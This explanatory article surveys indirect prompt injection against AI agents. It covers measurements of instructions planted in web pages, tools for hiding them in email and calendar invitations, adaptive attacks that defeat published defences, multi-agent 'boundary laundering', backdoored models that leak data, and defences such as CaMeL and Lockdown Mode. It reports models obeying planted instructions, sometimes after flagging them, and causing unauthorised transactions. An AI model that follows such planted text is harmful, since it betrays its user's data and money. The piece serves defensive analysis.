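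Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends with each page and that browsers do not display. The researchers counted every match in headers as genuine without having reviewers check them. This is reasonable, because a phrase telling a model to drop its instructions has no ordinary use in a header. But a match shows only that somebody wrote the text for a model, not that they meant harm.

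The confirmed instances were on 9,676 pages (about eight in a million) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). The paper's headline figure of 15,387 instances is higher because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet. The researchers searched these directly for the phrases, so the extra results cannot show how common such text is. They are also repetitive. About half of the 2,042 hosts in the combined collection carried the same short instruction, possibly because of a single widely copied server configuration.

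### What the instructions sought

The researchers sorted the combined collection by purpose. Some instances had more than one purpose, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Purpose of the text | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
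| Make automated visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain the model's hidden instructions or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

The most common template asked for random numbers. Someone whose assistant obeyed it would get a useless summary and lose nothing else.

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the two categories overlap heavily. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must appear in both rows of the table. Many site owners were probably trying to spoil their text for crawlers, which gather pages in bulk for AI training and other uses. The standard way to keep crawlers out is a file that states the owner's wishes, but AI agents do not consistently respect it. Planting nonsense for unwelcome crawlers is hardly an attack,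 although an assistant working for an ordinary reader may encounter the same text.

Site operators wrote 81% of the instances of planted instructions that the researchers found in Common Crawl, and people who had supplied material such as job advertisements wrote 18%. Comments and other user posts accounted for 220 instances, on 81 hosts. These deserve disproportionate attention because a stranger who can post on a busy site reaches readers who would never visit the stranger's own page.

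Promotional instructions have a clearer motive than disruptive ones, and most target AI search tools. One site supplied 541 of the 1,521 instances by repeating a claim to be the authoritative source on its subject. Another 48 instances praised job candidates to AI systems that screen applications. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported a related practice among ordinary businesses, having found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. These companies used the same entry route as the Copilot links, but to win customers. Clicking a button could make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source and favour it in later answers.

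Fewer than one instance in a thousand, 13 in total, attempted data theft. Nine of these were aimed only at the model's hidden instructions, and four at secrets such as access keys. Microsoft no longer regards the disclosure of hidden instructions as a vulnerability. Another 157 instances, on 24 hosts, contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. The study has no category for instructions to install software.

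The instructions also tended to stay in place. Of the pages the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, 66% already contained such text then. This persistence fits a joke or a notice to crawlers better than a criminal campaign, which usually has to move when security companies block its pages.

### What happened when models read them

To test the effect, the researchers randomly chose 100 different planted instructions, each on a real page, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, ranging from plain text to the server's complete response. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%).

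Models followed planted instructions most often in plain text, at a rate of 3.9% overall and 8% for the smallest models. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human visitors, so the passage looks like any other sentence. The rate for the complete response was only 0.2%, partly because the model produced no usable summary in about a quarter of those runs, mainly when the input was too long. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

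These figures are weak evidence about theft. A random sample of 100 instructions would probably include few requests for private data, and the models had no mailbox to search and no tools for sending anything. Most of the instructions were also crude, and a criminal who tested different wordings against a particular assistant would probably succeed more often.

Whether a model follows planted instructions also depends on the user's request. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes small tests in which three Claude models detected planted headers and did not act on them by default. When the user had told the models to follow the site's directions, they acted on the headers in seven of nine runs.

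### Other measurements

Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security for AI agents, and had searched a later Common Crawl archive, from September 2026. In 217 million responses, 7,959 sites sent a header meant for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers were ordinary pointers, for instance to a file describing the site for AI systems. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. In October Signals Corps also examined the description files on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two of them.

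In April, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. It looked for suspicious phrases, used Gemini to judge their purpose and had people check the results. It found pranks, promotion, attempts to deter crawlers and some harmless requests to add context to a summary. A few instructions were meant to obtain data, and the example Google gave was a site owner's experiment. Others were meant to make an agent delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

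Google found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the totals, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Its search also missed most social media because it used Common Crawl, which skips pages that require a login.

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, uses data that the company's products collect. Irrelevant output was still the most common aim, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of the attempts were meant to destroy data, compared with about 1% in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. A company that looks for dangerous websites will naturally find a larger share of dangerous text than a general archive contains, and Unit 42 gives no totals.

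Unit 42's individual cases include attempts at fraud. One page tried to make agents send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad-review system to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a real review system. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text intended to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

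Researchers disagree about how organised this activity is. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought templates shared between sites suggested "organized tooling". Shared wording is weak evidence of such tooling. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instances, and the most widely shared ones are requests for nonsense, which people can easily copy.

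### Injection tools for sale

Better evidence of criminal interest comes from underground forums. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported in July that sellers were advertising tools that add hidden instructions to emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Some mail programs automatically add invitations to the recipient's calendar, so an AI assistant could read an invitation before the recipient accepts it.

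Advertising a tool doesn't prove that it works. Proofpoint describes the tools as experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the sample PDFs. It had not seen criminals use injection regularly or on a large scale. It thinks this is because deceiving people still works very well, so criminals have little reason to change their methods. Injection could quickly become more common as more people connect assistants to their mail and bank accounts.

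Three of the four products deliver the text through email, attachments or invitations, which Common Crawl does not contain. The published attacks on Copilot also came through email, links and shared documents. Serious attackers may therefore have little need to use the web pages that these searches cover.

### From pages to victims

A page with a planted instruction harms someone only if an agent reads the page, obeys the instruction, and has both access to something worth taking and a way to send it out. Even a perfect count of these pages would therefore not give the number of people harmed.

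The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a million people have agents and each agent reads 100 pages a month, for a total of 100 million readings. One page in 100,000 contains a planted instruction, and one planted instruction in 100 seeks private data. Agents obey 2% of these instructions, and a quarter of the agents that obey hold valuable data and can send it out. Now suppose an attacker gets a data-stealing instruction onto one popular page, which 50,000 people's agents read that month.

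| Invented monthly figures | Instructions scattered across the web | One popular page |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of a page with a planted instruction | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Readings where the instruction seeks private data | 10 | 50,000 |
| Times an agent obeys | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Thefts | 0.05 | 250 |

The scattered instructions would cause about one theft every 20 months, while the popular page would cause 250 in a month. Adding that page would barely change the share of pages that contain an instruction. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, which should limit the number of readings, but a single popular page with an instruction could still cause more thefts than thousands of obscure pages.

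### Few victims or few visible victims?

Few victims have been documented, which could mean that the danger is overstated. The web searches support this view, since they found mostly pranks and notices to crawlers, which models seldom obeyed. Security companies also have a commercial reason to stress the threat. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising injection, but most of its evidence is of attempted attacks.

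The other possibility is that victims rarely find out. Victims of EchoLeak or Check Point's September attack on ChatGPT would have had almost nothing to notice. One of the calendar invitations Proofpoint examined included an instruction for the agent to delete the planted text afterwards. If a thief used a stolen password months later, an investigator would have many likelier explanations to consider first.

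The searches can miss attempts as well. They look for known phrases, mostly in English, and the house-sitting firm's polite question to Maya would probably match none of them. A site could also show its instructions only to AI agents. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, so servers can already distinguish bots from other visitors, though nothing suggests that these sites did so for an attack.

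People notice missing money and deleted files, so if web pages often made agents send payments or wipe disks, some victims would probably have complained publicly by now. Copying data leaves the original in place, so the lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that data theft is rare. But even undetected thefts require attempts, and all the web searches found very few. The evidence so far favours the view that the danger is overstated for the open web, but there is too little evidence to say whether it is overstated for email and shared documents.

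AI companies hold the most useful missing data, because their logs can contain the text an agent read and what it did next. Khodayari and colleagues have published the instructions they collected, without the site addresses. A company could search its logs for these instructions and count how often an agent then sent data to a destination unrelated to the user's request. It would also need to publish the number of sessions it searched. If agents had read thousands of data-stealing instructions and rarely obeyed, the danger would look overstated. Finding many thefts that no user had reported would show that victims are undercounted.

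Such a search would miss new wording, but researchers could also give test agents ordinary-looking mailboxes containing fake passwords that exist nowhere else. An attempt to log in with one would show that it had leaked, even if the researchers had never seen the instruction responsible. They would need many of these decoys if thefts are rare. Google and Microsoft could fill the larger gap, since they already scan incoming mail for spam and could report how many messages contain text addressed to an assistant.

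## Defences that limit what a deceived model can do

Developers can protect an assistant connected to a mailbox from planted instructions in two ways. They can make the model harder to deceive, so that it ignores a stranger's instructions and continues the user's task. They can also assume that some planted instructions will succeed and build the surrounding software so that a deceived model can do little harm. Most products use both. Training and filters lower the probability that an attack succeeds, but developers can measure that probability only with attacks that somebody has thought of. Limits on the assistant's actions work whatever the attacker writes, as long as they have no gaps.

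### Training and filters

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that separate the user's instruction from outside material in each training example. The model learns to follow the instruction and ignore any commands in the material. OpenAI trains against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, this training strengthens resistance to malicious instructions while preserving the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks.

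Filters process text before the model reads it and leave the model itself unchanged. Some use a separate classifier to block or delete passages that look like injected instructions. Simpler methods mark outside text to make its origin clearer, or repeat the user's request after it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods generally depend on learned behaviour and offer no hard guarantee.

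A filter can err by missing an attack, as Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email, or by deleting something the user needs. Ordinary mail often contains instructions, such as a request that Maya return a signed form by Friday, and she would want to see that request in her summary.

### Resistance figures and the number of attempts

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold. But OpenAI used its GPT-Red attacks for both training and testing, so the model would probably resist an unfamiliar attacker less well than these results suggest.

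Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, found a smaller improvement. It used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026, which covered programming, computer use and other tools. Attackers with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The attacks dated from April or earlier, and OpenAI released Astra in September, so the attackers had probably not designed them for Astra.

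Older figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card, show how much the results depend on the setting.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's mixed scenarios | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's mixed scenarios | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted programming environment | 200 | 0% |
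| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%.

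Real attempts are not independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200, whereas independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after about eight. The likely reason is that the average combines easy scenarios with hard ones. As an extreme example, if one scenario in 100 always worked and the other 99 never did, the success rate would be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100.

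Repeating an attack that a model already resists may therefore gain the attacker little. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next. Developers cannot calculate the risk over many attempts from the result of one, so they have to measure it, preferably with attackers who can change their approach.

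### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences, most of which had excellent results in their developers' own tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they blame the way those tests worked. Many used a fixed list of old attacks, and others used automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. In the researchers' own tests, a person or program repeatedly proposed an attack, observed the result and used it to improve the next one.

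One of the defences marked text to show the model what to trust, and another repeated the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for agents, succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Defences that trained the model on known attacks also failed.

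The researchers deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internal workings. A criminal attacking a commercial service would usually have less of both. Several of the researchers, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped to develop CaMeL, a competing approach based on system design, so they had an interest in showing that other defences were weak. But the human contestants, more than 500 of them, also got past every defence.

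Zhan, Fang and colleagues had similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing eight defences with success rates consistently above 50%. Adapting an attack is also becoming easier. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers had AI programming assistants read the code of three recent defences and design attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

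A near-zero result on a fixed test is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the danger, as is Astra's 8.5%. The drop from 27.0% is progress against known attacks, but a determined attacker who could experiment on Astra would probably succeed more often.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, which divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that cannot use tools.

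Suppose Maya asks her assistant to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email a summary to Tom. The planning model receives only her request and a description of the available tools, not the notes themselves. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, looks up Tom's address in Maya's contacts and sends him the summary.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them with a label that records where they came from and who may read them. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, a term also used in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns a summary. Because the summary derives from the notes, it inherits their label.

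Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, a rule written in advance for that tool. The policy might require that the address came from Maya or her contacts, and that the recipient has permission to read every source used in the message. Tom was at the meeting and has access to the notes, so the interpreter sends the email.

Suppose somebody had added a line to the notes asking for Maya's calendar. The quarantined model might follow it, and Tom might receive a strange summary. But the program contains no step that opens the calendar, and the quarantined model cannot add one. The house-sitting firm's email would fail for the same reason. A request to summarise unread mail produces a plan with no calendar lookup and no reply, so the question about August can only appear in the summary.

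*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that hostile text cannot send instructions back to the planning model but can still change a stored value that the plan uses. If Maya had asked the assistant to email the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, it might have taken the address from the notes. Anyone able to edit the notes could then have substituted their own address, and the program would have run as planned but sent the summary to the wrong person. The labels show that the address came from a shared document, so the policy can block the email.

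### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL's central guarantee, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that the agent's actions stay within a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new one. If Maya asks the agent to forward a message to Tom if it is urgent, a stranger may be able to trigger the forwarding by sounding urgent, but cannot make the program forward her bank statements instead.

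The guarantee does not ensure that what the quarantined model writes is true. A planted line could still make a summary misleading, and Maya might act on that summary. The policies are another weak point because somebody has to decide who may receive which data, and could make the rules loose enough to allow leaks or strict enough to block legitimate work.

CaMeL works well when the user's request determines the steps, as with the meeting notes, but badly when the agent has to read something before it can tell what to do, for example if Maya asks it to deal with whatever her landlord's email requires. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that system-level defences often gain security by restricting an agent's ability to adapt.

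On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *ToolFence* (2026) compared CaMeL with other defences and found it significantly slower than those that used prompts or filters.

Wen and colleagues' own system, AgentSys, gives up some certainty for flexibility. Ordinary agents keep everything they read in their context, so a planted instruction can influence the model again at every later step. When the researchers tested undefended agents on four-step tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the planted text arrived at the first step, 15.4% at the second, 5.9% at the third and never at the fourth.

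AgentSys gives each tool call to a separate worker, which reads the outside text in its own context. The worker can return only values in a predefined format, such as a date or a price, and ordinary code checks the format. The main agent can still change its plan as it learns more.

This isolation alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%. The full system's attack success rate on a second benchmark was 4.25%. With no attack, AgentSys completed 64.4% of AgentDojo's tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% completed by undefended agents, so isolation need not reduce the number of completed tasks. However, these attack success rates were measured on particular attacks and are not a guarantee like CaMeL's.

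### When several agents share a task

Companies increasingly divide large tasks among several agents, with a coordinator that passes work to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even when every agent runs CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a coordinator used one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send messages. The user wanted to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent both treated the contents as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

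The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also show that, under mild assumptions, every system of this type with more than one agent and a source of untrusted text lacks control-flow integrity as a whole. Protecting each agent individually still has some value, since it stopped a different published attack in all five trials, but that is too few to rule out the attack succeeding occasionally.

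The repair gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for data of uncertain origin. Only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with the two channels. The repaired system completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

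The 0.2% figure also illustrates the problem with fixed tests. The researchers had built an attack that succeeded by exploiting the gap, but someone who saw only that number might conclude that protecting each agent separately was almost enough. The test with CaMeL's policies switched off, on the other hand, may overstate the risk, because a rule allowing messages only to approved recipients would probably have stopped the outside email.

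### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is a simpler limit than CaMeL. It lets the model read untrusted text and private data in the same conversation but restricts how ChatGPT can send data out. OpenAI calls the setting "deterministic", meaning that fixed rules enforce it rather than the model's judgement. The company announced it in February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and in June began offering it to smaller businesses and personal accounts, including free ones.

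OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists the mode's restrictions. Deep research and agent mode are unavailable, ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, and users cannot give code from its Canvas editor network access. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, which blocks the method that EchoLeak used. Web browsing works only with cached copies of pages, so it sends no live request that an attacker running the website could receive.

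With the setting on, users can still upload files, generate images and share conversations, and ChatGPT keeps its memory. OpenAI recommends the setting for people and organisations that handle sensitive data, rather than for all users. A user can turn the setting off for a single chat.

Lockdown Mode does not restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, although programming agents often have access to valuable credentials. It also does not automatically disable every connected app in an administrator-managed workspace. The administrator has to choose which apps to allow, and OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an attacker could see.

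Willison (2026) thought the setting looked "really good" because it removes one condition of the lethal trifecta. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leave, and mentions apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that Check Point had found a way around the setting through another ChatGPT feature, and that OpenAI had fixed the problem on 18 September.

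Willison (2026) describes two cases from January in which other companies' limits on outgoing data also had gaps. Superhuman, an email assistant, allowed images from a Google address where anyone can create a form that records data. Anthropic's Claude Cowork restricted its outgoing traffic to approved addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could have an account. Fixed rules can therefore fail as badly as a trained model, although engineers can close the specific gap, as Superhuman did.

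### Fewer permissions and fewer questions

Least privilege, which GitHub applied when it stopped outsiders' workflows from writing to shared files, can also limit the damage from a deceived agent. Maya's assistant needs to read her mail to summarise it, but not to send anything. The software could grant permission to send only when she asks for a reply, and withdraw it afterwards. For programming agents, Willison recommends using credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little by stealing them.

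This approach cannot remove a permission that the task requires. An assistant that answers Maya's mail has to read strangers' messages and send replies, and it may also need her calendar. CaMeL's policies can help because they control which data the agent may send to which person, whereas an ordinary permission only controls whether it can send email.

Designers often leave the remaining risk to the user by having the agent ask for approval before each important action. This works best when requests are rare. Suppose an agent asks Maya for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker. On average, the first dangerous request would appear after about 250 days, and by then she would probably be approving requests out of habit. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved a plainly dangerous command, though they had much less time to form such a habit.

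Frequent requests also leave less time to examine each one. To judge a request to send an email, Maya needs to see the recipient and the content, and preferably where the assistant got the address, which CaMeL's labels could show. The labels could also reduce the number of requests, because the software could ask only when a stranger's text had supplied something important, such as the recipient of a payment.

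The protection that user approval gives also depends on whether the model or other software decides when to ask for it. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop for the user's approval, and tested the policy's effect on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra caused fewer unintended outcomes without the policy, and its overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

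OpenAI made these tasks difficult mainly through ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the results are better evidence about accidents than about attacks. A written policy only works if the model follows it, and a model that has accepted an attacker's instruction may also fail to ask for approval. Software outside the model can require approval whether or not the model asks for it, but the user still has to read the request.

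### A model altered before anyone installs it

Input filters cannot protect against a backdoored model, which has been trained to behave normally until a certain condition occurs and then act for an attacker. The harmful behaviour is in the model's weights and an innocent question can trigger it, so there is no planted instruction for the filter to find. Zhang and Pei (2026) demonstrated this in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* with an attack called Back-Reveal. It made agents leak stored personal information in tests covering three subject areas and three model architectures, and it still worked against systems that filtered retrieved text. Leaks grew over longer conversations. The attacker must first persuade people to install the altered model, so the risk is greatest for those who download models from strangers and run them with access to private data.

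Chu argues that a control in one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack located in another. By that reasoning, inspecting incoming text cannot reveal a fault in the model's weights. CaMeL's guarantee depends on the planning model working for the user, so it would not hold if that model had been altered. Limiting outgoing connections could still help because it does not depend on detecting the attack. Zhang and Pei accept that centrally hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed.

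### Can prompt injection be solved?

In a December 2025 post about protecting its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. The same month, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it might never be possible to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

CaMeL's developers share this view of the model but are more optimistic about the system around it. CaMeL fixes the plan before anyone's notes or emails reach a model, much as a programmer prevents SQL injection by fixing the database command before any visitor's data arrives. However, text in CaMeL can still determine which branch of the plan runs or make a summary false, whereas a visitor's data cannot change what a well-built database command does.

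The disagreement is thus partly about what "solved" means. The evidence from adaptive attacks supports OpenAI's pessimism if it means that a model never follows a stranger's instruction. But it could also mean that following the instruction cannot cause a particular harm, which CaMeL shows is possible for tasks whose steps the user's request determines.

Some failures may also be acceptable. Companies already employ people who occasionally fall for scams, and they manage the risk with spending limits, second signatures and insurance. In September 2025 The Economist compared AI security to Victorian engineering, in which builders used extra iron because they could not rely on its quality. Willison objected that this reasoning doesn't suit security, where even "99% is a failing grade". Unlike bridge builders, security engineers face attackers who search for weak points.

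The comparison with employees has a similar weakness. A scam that deceives one accountant may not deceive the next, but millions of people may use the same model, so an instruction that works on one person's assistant may work on many others. The vendor has the advantage of being able to retrain or restrict all those assistants at once, but only after somebody notices the attack.

Guarantees therefore matter most where a single successful attack would do great damage, such as with an agent that can authorise large payments or publish software. Better resistance is more useful for open-ended work, where a fixed plan would prevent the agent from doing its job. Maya's inbox falls between the two. CaMeL can summarise her mail while protecting her calendar completely, because the plan for a summary does not depend on what strangers write. An assistant that deals with her mail while she is away,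 however, has to act on some strangers' requests and decline others. CaMeL's policies could still stop it from revealing her holiday dates, but she would be relying on the model's judgement for anything the policies allow.
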